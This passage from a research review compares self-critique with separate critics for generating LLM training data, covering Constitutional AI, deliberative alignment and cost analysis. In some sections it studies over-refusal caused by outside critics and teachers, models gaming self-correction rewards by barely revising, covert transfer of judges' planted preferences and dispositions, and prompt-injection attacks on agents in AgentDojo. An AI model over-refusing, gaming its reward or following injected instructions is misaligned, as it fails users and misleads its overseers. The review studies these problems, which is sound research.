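If being given any solution makes the teacher's answers shorter, that shift affects both probabilities and largely cancels out. Training only to match the teacher given the right solution shortened the answers and left scores on mathematics benchmarks roughly flat. Training on the contrast between the two probabilities improved the scores.

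On the mathematics problems, using an expert's right solutions and the model's own wrong ones did not ruin the training. In a separate test on word puzzles, who wrote the solutions mattered less than whether they included reasoning. Training on the model's own solutions, with their long reasoning, increased the length of its reasoning from about 6,000 tokens to 12,800. When those solutions left out the reasoning, the length instead fell to about 1,200 tokens. It fell to about 600 when an expert's solutions, also without reasoning, replaced the model's right ones.

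### A stronger model's advice in the student's own actions

*Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from a larger model with text written by that model, for coding agents that work on a software project over many steps. In the advice condition, the larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, monitored the work of the student, Qwen3.5-9B, and sent short notes when it detected a problem. In the text condition, the larger model did the tasks itself.

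Each note names one problem, the evidence for it, a correction and a test for when the problem is solved. A separate check can reject the note before the student sees it. In one published run, an agent had repeated a search about eight times using an option its software didn't support. The critic suggested a command that would work, and the agent ran it word for word. Advice from a separate critic can therefore still bring some of the critic's own text into the student's output.

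The training set contained only successful runs, from 67 tasks. The student had solved each task at most once in three tries alone and at least once with the critic, and the larger model could solve it too. Mei and colleagues removed the critic's notes so that the student would learn to act well without them. On the 4.9% of turns where a note had arrived, they rewrote the note's diagnosis as the student's own reasoning. The data are therefore only roughly on-policy, but the student took nearly every action in them.

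| Training data for Qwen3.5-9B | Unseen projects (SWE-Bench Pro) | Different tasks and tools (Terminal-Bench 2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 23.6% |
| The larger model's own runs | 39.5% | 7.9% |
| The student's runs with the larger model's advice | 38.9% | 25.8% |

Training on the larger model's runs and training on the student's own runs, made with advice, helped equally on new projects of the same kind. On tasks with a different format and different tools, the student lost two-thirds of its ability after training on the larger model's runs but kept it after training on its own. The loss is far larger than the variation between test runs, about 2 points.

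This is the best evidence that a generator should carry out a stronger model's advice itself, but it comes from one student model, a small set of tasks and one outside benchmark. The two training sets also differed in size, with 8,378 examples of the student's actions and 3,476 of the larger model's, although they contained similar amounts of text. The choice of tasks favours advice, because the experiment left out tasks that only the larger model can solve, which direct distillation could have used.

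Mei and colleagues compared critics while the agents worked, keeping the acting model fixed, but did not train the student on runs guided by its own criticism. Qwen3.5-9B gained at most 2.7 points from self-critique, but 12.4 on Terminal-Bench and 15.0 on SWE-Bench Pro with GPT-5.6 Sol as its critic. The more capable Qwen3.8-27B gained 6.2 points from self-critique on DeepSWE, a set of harder engineering tasks, at least as much as from Claude's advice. A weak student thus has more to gain from outside advice, at least in the number of successful runs available for training.

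### A model's own text goes out of date

A generator's older text may no longer resemble what it writes now. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) showed how much this matters when a model learns to correct itself. The Google DeepMind team collected wrong and right answers to mathematics problems from Gemini 1.5 Flash, paired them as examples of corrections, and fine-tuned the same model on the pairs. They compared this with SCoRe, a reinforcement learning method in which the model practises on its current mistakes.

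| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Repairs | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Recorded corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of two right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Fine-tuning on recorded corrections mostly taught the model to leave its answers alone. As training went on, it got better at correcting the original model's mistakes and worse at correcting its own. A Gemini 1.0 Pro model trained this way showed the same pattern with programs. It repaired 59.8% of faulty programs written by an older model, PaLM 2, up from 47.3%, but when it revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

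Fresh text fixes only part of the problem. Even with reinforcement learning on current answers, a model can earn its reward by writing the best first answer it can and then barely changing it. SCoRe therefore begins by training the second answer while holding the first close to the original model's. It then trains both, with a bonus of

α × (reward for the second answer − reward for the first)

where α is a positive constant. A repair earns the bonus and damage incurs an equal penalty.

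These results concern how well a model corrects answers, but most revision data are meant to improve its first answer. SCoRe had no advantage there, since ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers raised first-answer accuracy to 61.8%, slightly above SCoRe's 60.0%. Stale data may still weaken DPO, because the generator learns little from a rejected answer if it no longer makes that mistake. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) serves both purposes by training a model to revise its answers and then to give the improved answer on the first attempt.

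In *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the same mismatch in critiques. They trained a model on recorded critiques for three rounds and had each version criticise the solutions of all three. The third version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.5% on the second version's solutions but only 24.8% on its own, and a DeepSeek model showed the same pattern. The researchers attribute this to outdated training data. However, all three versions scored lowest on the third version's solutions, and the third version scored higher on them than the other two versions did. The improved model's remaining errors may have been harder to criticise, as Saunders and colleagues had found with summaries.

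The proposed remedy, SCOP, has the current model write a solution, critiques of it and several corrections for each critique. A critique's reward is the share of its corrections that are right, minus a penalty if fixed rules detect that it invented a fault. With SCOP, the Qwen model averaged 78.4% on four sets of mathematics problems after correcting its own answers, compared with 74.8% with three rounds of training on recorded critiques. The DeepSeek model averaged 68.8%, compared with 63.4%.

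Fresh data can't be the whole reason, because SCoRe also uses the model's current answers and scored slightly below the recorded critiques in both comparisons. SCOP's rewards for useful critiques probably contributed. The models also learned from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as well as from themselves, because it wrote the critiques and corrections they started from.

### When the generator cannot carry out the advice

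The generator can't always act on a good critique. Qwen3.5-9B solved none of the DeepSWE tasks, whichever critic Mei and colleagues gave it, so the critiques produced no successful runs to train on. Yang and colleagues found that weak revisers can also spoil good answers while following sound advice. In such cases, only a stronger reviser can supply examples of the missing skill.

The quality of the revised text also seems to matter more than which model wrote it. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the preferred answers largely determines how well DPO works, and that the rejected answers matter much less. So a stronger reviser should help if its answers are better.

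D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found evidence on both sides. In one of their datasets, the Llama model wrote both answers and GPT-4 Turbo only chose the better one. The table gives the best gain, in percentage points, on the June and August versions of the MixEval-Hard benchmark.

| Source of the preferred answer | DPO, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, June | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's better answer, chosen by GPT-4 Turbo | 4.00 | 5.20 | 4.65 | 5.35 |
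| GPT-4 Turbo's revision | 0.55 | 5.05 | 7.65 | 5.95 |

The model learned more from its own text when trained with DPO, but more from the stronger model's revisions when trained with APO-zero, which always raises the likelihood of the preferred answer. Text from another model can therefore be the better choice if the training method suits it.

When a generator can't yet revise its own text, a light edit by a stronger model is a reasonable compromise. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* uses this approach for its 3-billion-parameter model, which mostly failed to repair its own attempts. The stronger model's edits were less likely under the smaller model than its own text, but much more likely than the stronger model's full solutions. Once the generator can carry out corrections, it can do the rewriting itself.

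### Which comparisons mix up the critic and the author?

Several results that seem to compare self-critique with a stronger critic also change who writes the training text, or lack a self-critique condition altogether.

| Study | Training text with self-critique | Training text with a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Song and colleagues | The generator's critiques | DeepSeek-R1's critiques |
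| Zhang and colleagues | The generator's revisions | The generator's revisions |
| Kim and colleagues | Not tested | The generator's revisions |
| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues | Not tested | GPT-4 Turbo's revisions |
| Mei and colleagues | Not tested | The student's runs or the larger model's |

The tie that Wang, Song and colleagues found between self-critique and critique by DeepSeek-R1 is therefore hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1's critiques may have been better, but the disadvantage of learning another model's text may have cancelled the benefit. That disadvantage was probably small here, because the generator had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

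Zhang and colleagues found that self-critique and critiques from GPT-4o worked about equally well. Their comparison doesn't have this problem because the generator wrote every revision, though GPT-4o wasn't really the stronger model at math. Xie and colleagues also kept the reviser fixed, but they didn't train a generator on the revisions.

None of these studies includes P(G, G, S), in which the generator criticises its own answer and the stronger model writes the revision. Comparing models trained on this data with models trained on P(G, G, G), P(G, S, G) and P(G, S, S) would show how much of the stronger model's benefit comes from its criticism and how much from its writing.

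## Which critic works when models are trained on written principles?

Developers also use critique and revision to make models more honest or less harmful, and no answer key can settle whether such a revision is an improvement. The critic works from a written principle, such as an instruction to remove harmful content, and has to decide what counts as harmful in the answer it is reading. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), the method succeeds only if

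R(y1) > R(y0)

where R scores how well an answer follows the principles. In the pens problem, anyone can work out R by looking for 29. For harm or honesty, somebody has to supply R, and whoever does so applies their own reading of the principles.

Suppose a user asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. One critic objects that the answer names a toxic combination, and another objects that it is too vague to keep anyone safe. Both objections follow from a principle about preventing harm, but revisions based on the first would train the generator to give less detail, and revisions based on the second would train it to give more. Filtering the revisions can't settle which objection is right, because the filter also relies on an interpretation of the same principle.

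### Self-critique in Constitutional AI

The method began with self-critique. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started from a model that they had trained with human feedback only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests. They gave it a prompt written to provoke a harmful answer. They then used one fixed instruction to have the model identify what was harmful, unethical or illegal in its response, and another to have it rewrite the response without those faults. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The model then criticises its answer, saying that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and revises it to advise against the idea.

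The revision then replaced the original answer, and the cycle repeated until each prompt had four revisions. Each cycle used one of 16 principles, drawn at random, and each principle paired a critique instruction with a revision instruction. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the researchers put worked examples in the prompt.

They ran this on 182,831 prompts, about 42,500 written by people and the rest by a model. They used the revisions from all four cycles as training data and describe no filter. To preserve helpfulness, they added two ordinary answers from the helpful model for each of 135,296 harmless prompts. They then trained a pretrained model, without the earlier helpfulness training, on this mixture.

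Crowdworkers who compared the trained models found the new model less harmful but also less helpful than the purely helpful model. It was still more harmful than a model trained on human judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness. A further stage of reinforcement learning, in which a language model chose the better of two answers according to a sampled principle, reduced harm much more.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critique was necessary, by asking models of different sizes to revise their answers without critiquing them first. They evaluated only the revised answers, using a preference model trained on human judgements to score them for harmlessness. Critiques raised the scores of smaller models but made no noticeable difference for larger ones, although the critiqued revisions always scored slightly higher.

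When models revised summaries, Saunders and colleagues found that self-written critiques helped only the larger ones, the reverse of the result in Constitutional AI. The revision instructions may explain the difference. In Constitutional AI, the request to revise already lists the kinds of content to remove, so a large model can act on it without a critique, while a smaller one may need to spell out the problem first. Each summary has its own faults, and the critic must be capable enough to find them.

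The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than the original responses. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

The experiment did not include a separate critic. The model also criticised its answers in the same conversation in which it wrote them, an arrangement in which models were too lenient about their own code. Self-critique probably worked anyway because the helpful model could already recognise that acts such as breaking into a network were wrong. Its training had rewarded compliance, but a new instruction was enough to make it identify the harm. The experiment provides much less evidence about values that a model misunderstands.

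### The same pipeline in a smaller model

*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated the procedure with Llama 3 8B. The model answered harmful questions from one of Anthropic's datasets, criticised its answers using Anthropic's published principles and revised them. Zhang then trained the model with supervised learning on about 10,000 questions, each paired with its final revision. The resulting model answered harmful questions twice each, GPT-4o picked the less harmful answer, and Zhang trained the model on 5,000 of these pairs with DPO.

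| | Before | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts that succeeded (HeX-PHI) | 71% | 42% |
| Conversation quality, first turn (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| Conversation quality, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |

The model became less harmful but also less useful, and it began to repeat itself, ending some answers in a loop of polite farewells. Zhang traced this to the supervised stage, where many of the final revisions contained strings of repeated emojis. The model had apparently learned repetition from these revisions and extended it to whole sentences.

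Zhang suggests the model lost points for helpfulness because it declined some toxic questions. But nearly all of the loss came in the second turn, which the repetition could explain at least as well, since a first answer full of farewells is a poor basis for a follow-up. The training mixture may also have contributed. Bai and colleagues added about 270,000 ordinary helpful answers to their revisions, and Zhang describes no such addition.

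Zhang proposes that a more advanced model should oversee the small model's revisions and clean them before training, but did not test this. The proposal is reasonable, though the collapse is weak evidence for it, because a short script could have deleted the repeated emojis. The experiment lacked a filter, and it doesn't show that a stronger critic would have given better advice about harm. Zhang also concludes that self-improvement emerges only in larger models, which one experiment with one size of model can't establish.

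The gain in safety is equally hard to credit to self-critique, because GPT-4o, a much stronger model, judged the preference pairs and Zhang reports results only for the final model. One example shows how the judge can influence the training data. The question was which bank robbers in history had been most effective at getting away with it. One answer gave no information, on the grounds that the research would be immense, while the other commented on the seriousness of the crime. GPT-4o chose the first. The principle asked only for the less harmful answer, which favours answers with no content.

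Small models also differ in how they revise their own answers. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) used a similar cycle of self-critique and revision on harmful requests, with a revision prompt that favoured a polite refusal with an explanation. Only one model, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, consistently turned blunt rejections into explanations. This result describes the revised answers, not the effect of training on them.

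### Would another model read the principle the same way?

Developers who want a model to have particular values can choose principles that match. For example, the Swiss AI Initiative aligned its Apertus model with principles derived from Swiss constitutional values, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026). But the critic's interpretation of the principles matters as well as their wording, and several studies have measured how much models differ in their interpretations. These studies all collected verdicts on finished answers and did not include revision or training.

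In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three models judge 5,000 answers by OpenAI's models against the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers as violations or unclear cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 35.5%. Each pair of models agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

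The researchers checked the disagreements and found that most came from different interpretations of the text, not from oversights. One user wanted a science curriculum for home schooling that left out evolution and climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 accepted this because the curriculum contained no falsehoods, while Claude considered the omission itself a breach of the principle on factual accuracy. On a question about how banks assess loans, o3 objected to a missing disclaimer but Claude was satisfied. Neither model was consistently stricter, so a developer couldn't correct for the difference by adjusting a threshold.

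The prompts were designed to set two values against each other, so these rates overstate disagreement on everyday questions. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) used real chatbot conversations instead. Five open-weight models judged whether answers complied with 56 rules adapted from the principles Anthropic published for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the cases. For a rule about showing a desire solely for humanity's benefit, at least one dissented in over 85% of cases.

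"At least one of five" is a loose standard, because if each model independently departed from the usual reading in only 13% of cases, at least one would do so in half of all cases. The amount of disagreement still varies greatly between rules, which suggests that the wording causes much of it. He and colleagues reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules by telling the models how to interpret them, for instance narrowly or broadly, although not every instruction helped with every rule. They also suggest that Constitutional AI might produce quite different models from the same rules if applied to a different base model.

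A model doesn't always agree with itself when it applies the same principle twice. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had six models apply principles to pairs of answers. When two different models both considered a principle relevant, they favoured the same answer 73% of the time. When one model applied the principle twice, the figure was 81%. Most of the 27% disagreement between models therefore also occurs when a single model repeats the task, which leaves about 8 points for differences in how the models read the text.

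When the generator and a separate critic disagree about a written principle, both readings may be defensible, whereas in mathematics at least one of them must be wrong and the answer key shows which. The critic may have caught a value that the generator misapplied, or it may have replaced one acceptable reading with another, and the critique alone isn't enough to tell which. The problem is smallest for principles that state a checkable requirement. Jin and colleagues obtained their large gains from a weak critic on explicit instructions about form and wording, which left little to interpret.

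### Human critiques in place of principles

Another way to fix the interpretation is to train the critic on human examples. For *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (2023), Jin, Mehri and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts, each with an answer written by a person or a fairly weak model. Annotators scored each answer, described its good and bad points, and rewrote it. They could change only what their critique mentioned, and a second annotator reviewed the work. The researchers then trained Falcon-40B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to write the critique and the revision.

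The trained model revised ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions. GPT-4 compared the revisions with the originals, and the revisions had a win rate of 56.6%, with ties counted as half a win. With human raters, the rate was 58.2%. On 80 questions, a result this small could easily be chance, but the rate rose to 65.9% after five rounds of revision, which is less likely to be chance. GPT-4 may have favored longer answers in some cases, since many of the revisions it rejected were shorter or less structured than the originals.

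Here the separate model wrote both the critiques and the revisions, so the result doesn't show the effect of its critiques alone. Other tests in the study measured the two skills separately and found the model much better at fixing answers than at finding their faults. On answers with known faults, its critiques scored 3.2 out of 5 for how well they covered the fault, against 3.7 for ChatGPT's. When the researchers supplied a good critique, the model's revisions scored 4.9 for following it.

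The critique step had some value. When human raters compared revisions from a model trained to write critiques with those from a model trained to revise without critiques, the first model had a win rate of 54%. Its win rate was 57% when GPT-4 was the judge.

Jin, Mehri and colleagues suggest using such revisions to improve a training set, but they did not train a generator on them. Their annotators mainly criticised relevance, completeness and clarity, so the study shows that a thousand examples can teach a general idea of quality, but it offers little evidence on disputed questions of harm, where annotators would disagree more.

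### A second opinion before training

Peer criticism under safety principles has done better than self-critique in at least one test. *RedDebate* (2025) compared Constitutional AI-style self-critique with a debate in which several models commented on one another's answers. With the same number of revision steps, the debate left fewer unsafe answers. The debate also had a memory of lessons from earlier failures, while the self-critic had a fixed list of rules, so the gain may have come from the memory rather than the other models. *RedDebate* tested only the revised answers.

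Training results are also available for using an outside check to filter a model's own revisions. In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026), a Qwen3-8B agent repaired its own failures and a verifier scored the repairs before training. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, 54.0% of attacks on the trained agent succeeded and it completed 39.2% of its tasks. When the agent was trained without the verifier's scores, 62.1% of attacks succeeded and it completed 28.1% of its tasks. The researchers conclude that a model's own repairs should not serve directly as training labels.

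OpenAI has gone further and dropped the critique. In the method described in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the company first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data. It then puts the relevant part of its safety policy into the model's instructions and collects the model's reasoning and answers. A reward model that is also given the policy filters these outputs. OpenAI removes the policy text before supervised training, so that the model has to learn the policy's content. The same reward model then supplies rewards in reinforcement learning.

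In this design, the generator reads the policy before it answers, whereas Constitutional AI applies a principle afterwards. The judge can reject an answer but can't suggest a better one, so the generator writes all the training text. OpenAI reports that its o1 model was more reliable than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time at both resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards and accepting harmless requests. But o1 differed from those models in much more than its safety data, so the comparison doesn't show what the judge contributed.

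*On deliberative alignment*, a critical essay, objects that the method makes the model the judge of its own outputs. OpenAI shows the generator and the reward model as separate components in a diagram, but doesn't explain in its announcement how closely they are related. The objection would be strongest if they share a base model and so interpret the policy the same way. Even if the judge is unrelated to the generator, its misreading of the policy would affect training twice, because the same judge selects the supervised examples and later rewards the answers.

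OpenAI has also described a grader with less room for interpretation, in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. A fixed language model assesses specific statements about an answer, such as that it complies, apologises or sounds judgemental. A simple formula combines the results, with weights fitted to a small set of prompts that serves as a limited answer key, because the developers have specified the right type of response for each.

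| Method | Who criticises | Who writes the training text | Check before supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | The generator | The generator | None described |
| Zhang's version | The generator | The generator | None described |
| Jin, Mehri and colleagues | A model trained on human critiques | No generator trained | No generator trained |
| Deliberative alignment | Nobody | The generator, with the policy in view | A reward model with the policy in view |

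None of these methods compares a generator trained on self-critiqued revisions with one trained on a separate critic's under the same principles.

### Imported refusals and hidden preferences

In safety training, the most obvious habit that a separate model can pass on is refusal. A critic that objects to every mention of a dangerous subject will do very well on harmful prompts, and its fault will appear only on harmless ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) uses one strong model to locate unsafe passages and reports that this critic was about 98% accurate on 100 hand-made examples. The examples were 43 high-severity, 38 medium-severity and 19 low-severity violations, so the test seems to have included no harmless answers, in which case it could not have detected false alarms.

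Over-refusal is well documented in models trained on text written by an outside model. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) notes that several later versions of OpenAI's method take the safety reasoning from a separate teacher model instead of the model being trained. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, which is a good reason to use them. But *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, found that training on external teachers' data made attacks much less successful while increasing refusals of benign requests. It also moved the models' weights and outputs further from the original's.

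Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, explain the unnecessary drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let π be the generator's probabilities over possible answers to a prompt, and let A be the answers that a safety filter accepts. For any set of training answers q that contains only accepted ones,

KL(q ‖ π) = −log π(A) + KL(q ‖ πA)

where π(A) is the chance that the filter accepts one of the generator's answers, and πA is the generator's own distribution over the accepted answers. The left-hand side measures how far training has to move the model. If the filter accepts a quarter of its answers, the first term on the right is log 4, or about 1.39, and no choice of data can avoid it. The other term is zero only if the training answers follow the generator's own distribution. A teacher with different habits makes it positive, even if all the teacher's answers are safe.

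ThinkSafe therefore has the generator write its own safety data, using a prompt that steers it towards refusal, and a separate guard model filters the results. DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Qwen3 models trained on these data became substantially safer and kept competitive reasoning scores. The steering moves the data slightly away from the ideal distribution, and the equation assumes the filter's verdicts are correct. A guard that rejects harmless answers would still teach the model to over-refuse, even though the generator wrote the data.

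These studies concern outside models that write revisions more than outside models that critique, but a critic's objections determine what changes even when the generator writes the revision. Developers can add a check for excessive refusal. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), several agents discuss a request with reference to safety policies, and a separate refiner then removes repetitive reasoning that might teach a model to refuse too much. The agent experiment on self-repair shows why such a check matters. Without the objective that discouraged over-refusal, attacks succeeded about as often, at 55.8%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 39.2% to 30.2%.

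A judge can also pass on preferences that nobody can see in the data. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) used a judge with a preference for a particular animal to choose between lists of numbers written by a neutral student. Training on those choices tended to increase the student's preference for the animal. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that scores alone could have this effect, and that undesirable dispositions could spread in the same way. The shifts were small and appeared in fewer than half of their main experiments.

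This gives one reason to prefer a critic or judge from a different model family. In Magistrali and colleagues' main experiments, the judge and student shared a base model, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another family. The protection isn't complete, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that some hidden effects in preference data reach unrelated models. In all three studies, the researchers deliberately planted the preference, so the results show that transfer is possible but not how often it happens with ordinary judges.

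None of them tested written critiques, which can pass on a critic's values much more directly because the reviser acts on their recommendations. But a developer can check critiques before training by running the critic on a few hundred harmless answers and reading its objections, whereas a bare score gives no reasons.

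## What does a separate critic cost?

A developer who replaces self-critique with a separate critic may have to pay for dearer critiques, memory for another model, training for the critic, and further training when the generator changes. If the critic is a commercial model, the provider's terms may also rule out the project. Self-critique costs money too, mostly on attempts that produce nothing worth training on. A fair comparison therefore looks at the cost of each usable revision, meaning one that passes the filter:

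cost per usable revision = (generation + critique + revision) ÷ yield + critic training ÷ number of usable revisions

The yield is the share of attempts that end in a usable revision.

Suppose that an attempt has three steps and that each costs 1 unit when the generator does it. An attempt with self-critique then costs 3 units, and if 10% of attempts succeed, each usable revision costs 30. A stronger critic that costs 4 units per critique brings an attempt to 6 units, so 20% of attempts must succeed to match self-critique. A trained copy of the generator still costs 3 units per attempt. If 20% of its attempts succeed, each usable revision costs 15 units before the cost of training. If training costs 300,000 units, the developer saves that much after 20,000 usable revisions. For a developer who needs only 5,000, each would cost 75 units, including training.

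### How much of an attempt is the critique?

The three steps rarely take the same amount of computation. The computation needed to write a token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so a 0.6-billion-parameter critic needs about a fiftieth as much per token as a 32-billion-parameter one. Using the small critic in place of self-critique cuts the computation for an attempt from 3 units to about 2. It therefore takes less computation to produce the same amount of revision data if its yield is more than about two-thirds of self-critique's. That seems achievable on the tasks Yang and colleagues used, where the critic's size had little effect on the revised answers, but they reported average scores instead of yields. Shrinking the reviser would not be worth the computation saved, since small revisers often made answers worse.

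For agents, the critique is a tiny part of the work, because it is only a few lines long and the revision is a whole new attempt at a long task. Li and colleagues timed ECHO, their method for updating a critic alongside the generator, on sixteen Nvidia H20 GPUs, using a generator and a critic with 4 billion parameters each.

| Training time in seconds | Shopping | Household tasks | Science experiments | Web search |
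|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 10 | 14 | 10 | 17 |
| Critiques | 10 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Revised attempts | 272 | 541 | 192 | 581 |
| Total, including updates | 327 | 592 | 231 | 649 |
| Total without a critic | 273 | 519 | 184 | 581 |

Writing the critiques took 1% to 4% of the time. Even a critic four times slower would have added at most about 12%. The whole method took 11% to 25% longer than ordinary reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues attribute most of the extra time to the longer text the agent reads when it revises. On the shopping task, however, the longer text accounts for only 13 of the 54 extra seconds.

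A separate critic also takes up memory. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 32-billion-parameter critic fill 64 gigabytes, which is most of the memory on a large GPU, and training the critic takes several times as much. A developer building a fixed dataset can avoid holding both models in memory at once by generating all the answers, loading the critic to generate all the critiques, and then reloading the generator to write the revisions. Swapping models this way is harder when both are trained together, because every training step alternates between them.

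### What reported yields imply

Xie and colleagues report repairs on three sets of programming problems, and these results can replace the invented yields. In the table, only repairs count as usable, and each step still costs 1 unit for both the generator, Qwen2.5-Coder, and the trained critic, which is the same size. The last column gives the highest price per critique at which GPT-4o would match self-critique. The yields are for revised programs, and nobody trained a generator on those programs.

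| Problems | Self-critique: yield | Cost per repair | Trained critic: yield | Cost per repair, before training | GPT-4o: yield | Break-even price of GPT-4o's critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 2.30% | 130 | 4.73% | 63 | 4.85% | 4.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 2.50% | 120 | 3.39% | 88 | 2.32% | 0.8 |
| MBPP+ | 3.49% | 86 | 2.43% | 123 | 3.81% | 1.3 |

On the hard CodeContests problems, a developer could pay over four times as much for GPT-4o's critique as for self-critique and still break even. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o's critique would have to be cheaper than self-critique to break even, because it led to about 13 repairs and self-critique led to about 14. A difference that small is unreliable, but it gives no reason to pay more for GPT-4o.

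The trained critic halves the cost of a repair on CodeContests but raises it by more than 40% on the basic problems of MBPP+. On problems like those in MBPP+, a developer who runs unit tests and keeps only repairs would never recover the cost of training the critic. The critic did less damage than self-critique on MBPP+, which matters to a developer who keeps every revision.

Extra rounds of critique soon become inefficient. On CodeContests, the share of problems repaired with the trained critic rose from 4.73% after one round to 7.27% after two and 8.12% after three. If each added round uses 2 units, the second round takes about 79 units per additional repair and the third about 235. Starting again with a new program takes 63 units per repair. The true figures for the later rounds are somewhat lower, because the process stops as soon as the critic approves a program.

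### How long does a trained critic take to pay for itself?

Xie and colleagues don't report training hours, but their settings allow a rough estimate of the work involved. They sampled four programs for each of 18,820 problems, wrote eight critiques of each program, and went through the set twice. This produced about 1.2 million critiques of up to 768 tokens each, and the same number of revisions, which had to be run against test cases. Including the original programs and the examples for the first stage of training, the total is about 2.5 million pieces of text, not counting the computation needed to update the critic's weights.

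At the CodeContests yields, the trained critic saves 67 units per repair, so it takes about 38,000 repairs to make up for the units used to train it. Collecting that many would take about 800,000 attempts, or 42 for every problem in the training set. At the LiveCodeBench yields, making up for the training would take about 80,000 repairs. For comparison, Kim and colleagues trained their writing model on 6,000 pairs. At that scale, training a critic makes sense only if it improves the data or if developers can also use it for something else, such as checking answers after deployment.

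Training a smaller critic saves less compute than its size suggests, because the generator has to revise its output in response to every critique before the critic can receive a reward. Akyürek and colleagues trained a small critic for GPT-3, and every reward still required a revision by GPT-3, though their approach avoided fine-tuning and storing a separate version of the large model for each task.

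The estimate also assumes that the developer trains the critic only once. If the generator changes so much that the critic becomes outdated, the critic has to be trained again. In the invented case, if the developer repeated the full training after every 10,000 usable revisions, each usable revision would cost 45 units, compared with 30 for self-critique. Updating an existing critic should cost less than training a new one, and ECHO's timings suggest that continuous updates are practical when the generator is already in reinforcement learning. They are much harder to justify for a developer who only wants to collect one dataset.

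### The waste in self-critique

At a yield of 10%, 27 of the 30 units spent on each usable revision go to attempts that the filter rejects. The filter has to check those attempts too. If a judge model uses 1 unit per check, a usable revision takes 40 units with self-critique and 20 with the trained critic. The critic then saves 20 units per usable revision instead of 15, so the savings cover its training after 15,000 revisions instead of 20,000. The more units each check uses, the more a critic with a higher yield saves.

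A low yield also raises the share of bad revisions in the training set when the filter is imperfect. Suppose a judge accepts every good revision and 5% of the bad ones. From 100 attempts with self-critique, it accepts 10 good revisions and 4.5 bad ones, so 31% of the training set is bad. With a 20% yield, it accepts 20 good revisions and 4 bad ones, and the bad share falls to 17%. To get equally clean data from self-critique, the developer would need a stricter judge or several checks.

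Without a filter, the biggest drawback can be that revision spoils correct answers. Akyürek and colleagues had GPT-3 criticise and revise its own attempts to alphabetise lists, and the share in the right order fell from 63.7% to 21.6%. Self-critique must have spoiled at least about two-thirds of the correct lists, and training on all the revisions would have meant training mostly on errors. With another version of GPT-3, accuracy fell only from 63.6% to 58.6%.

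With an answer key, a developer can avoid most of this by checking the original answers and criticising only the wrong ones. For a generator that gets 60% right, the average attempt then takes 1.8 units instead of 3, and revision can't damage right answers. A separate critic that takes 4 units per critique would then need a yield of about 17%, instead of 20%, to match self-critique with a yield of 10%.

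### Would more samples be cheaper?

A developer could also drop the critic, sample more answers and keep the right ones. A critique and a revision together cost 2 units, the same as two fresh answers. If each fresh answer is right with probability p, critique is the better buy only when

share of wrong answers repaired > 1 − (1 − p)²

With p at 10%, the threshold is 19%. Xie and colleagues simulated this case with a weak critic, which repaired 15% of wrong answers, and a strong one, which repaired 30%. Both beat plain sampling for the same number of solutions, but that comparison doesn't count the compute used for critiques. If each critique counts as a step, the weak critic is worse than no critic. With nine steps and a perfect filter, nine fresh answers include a right one 61% of the time, while one answer followed by four rounds of critique and revision succeeds 53% of the time with the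 weak critic and 78% with the strong one.

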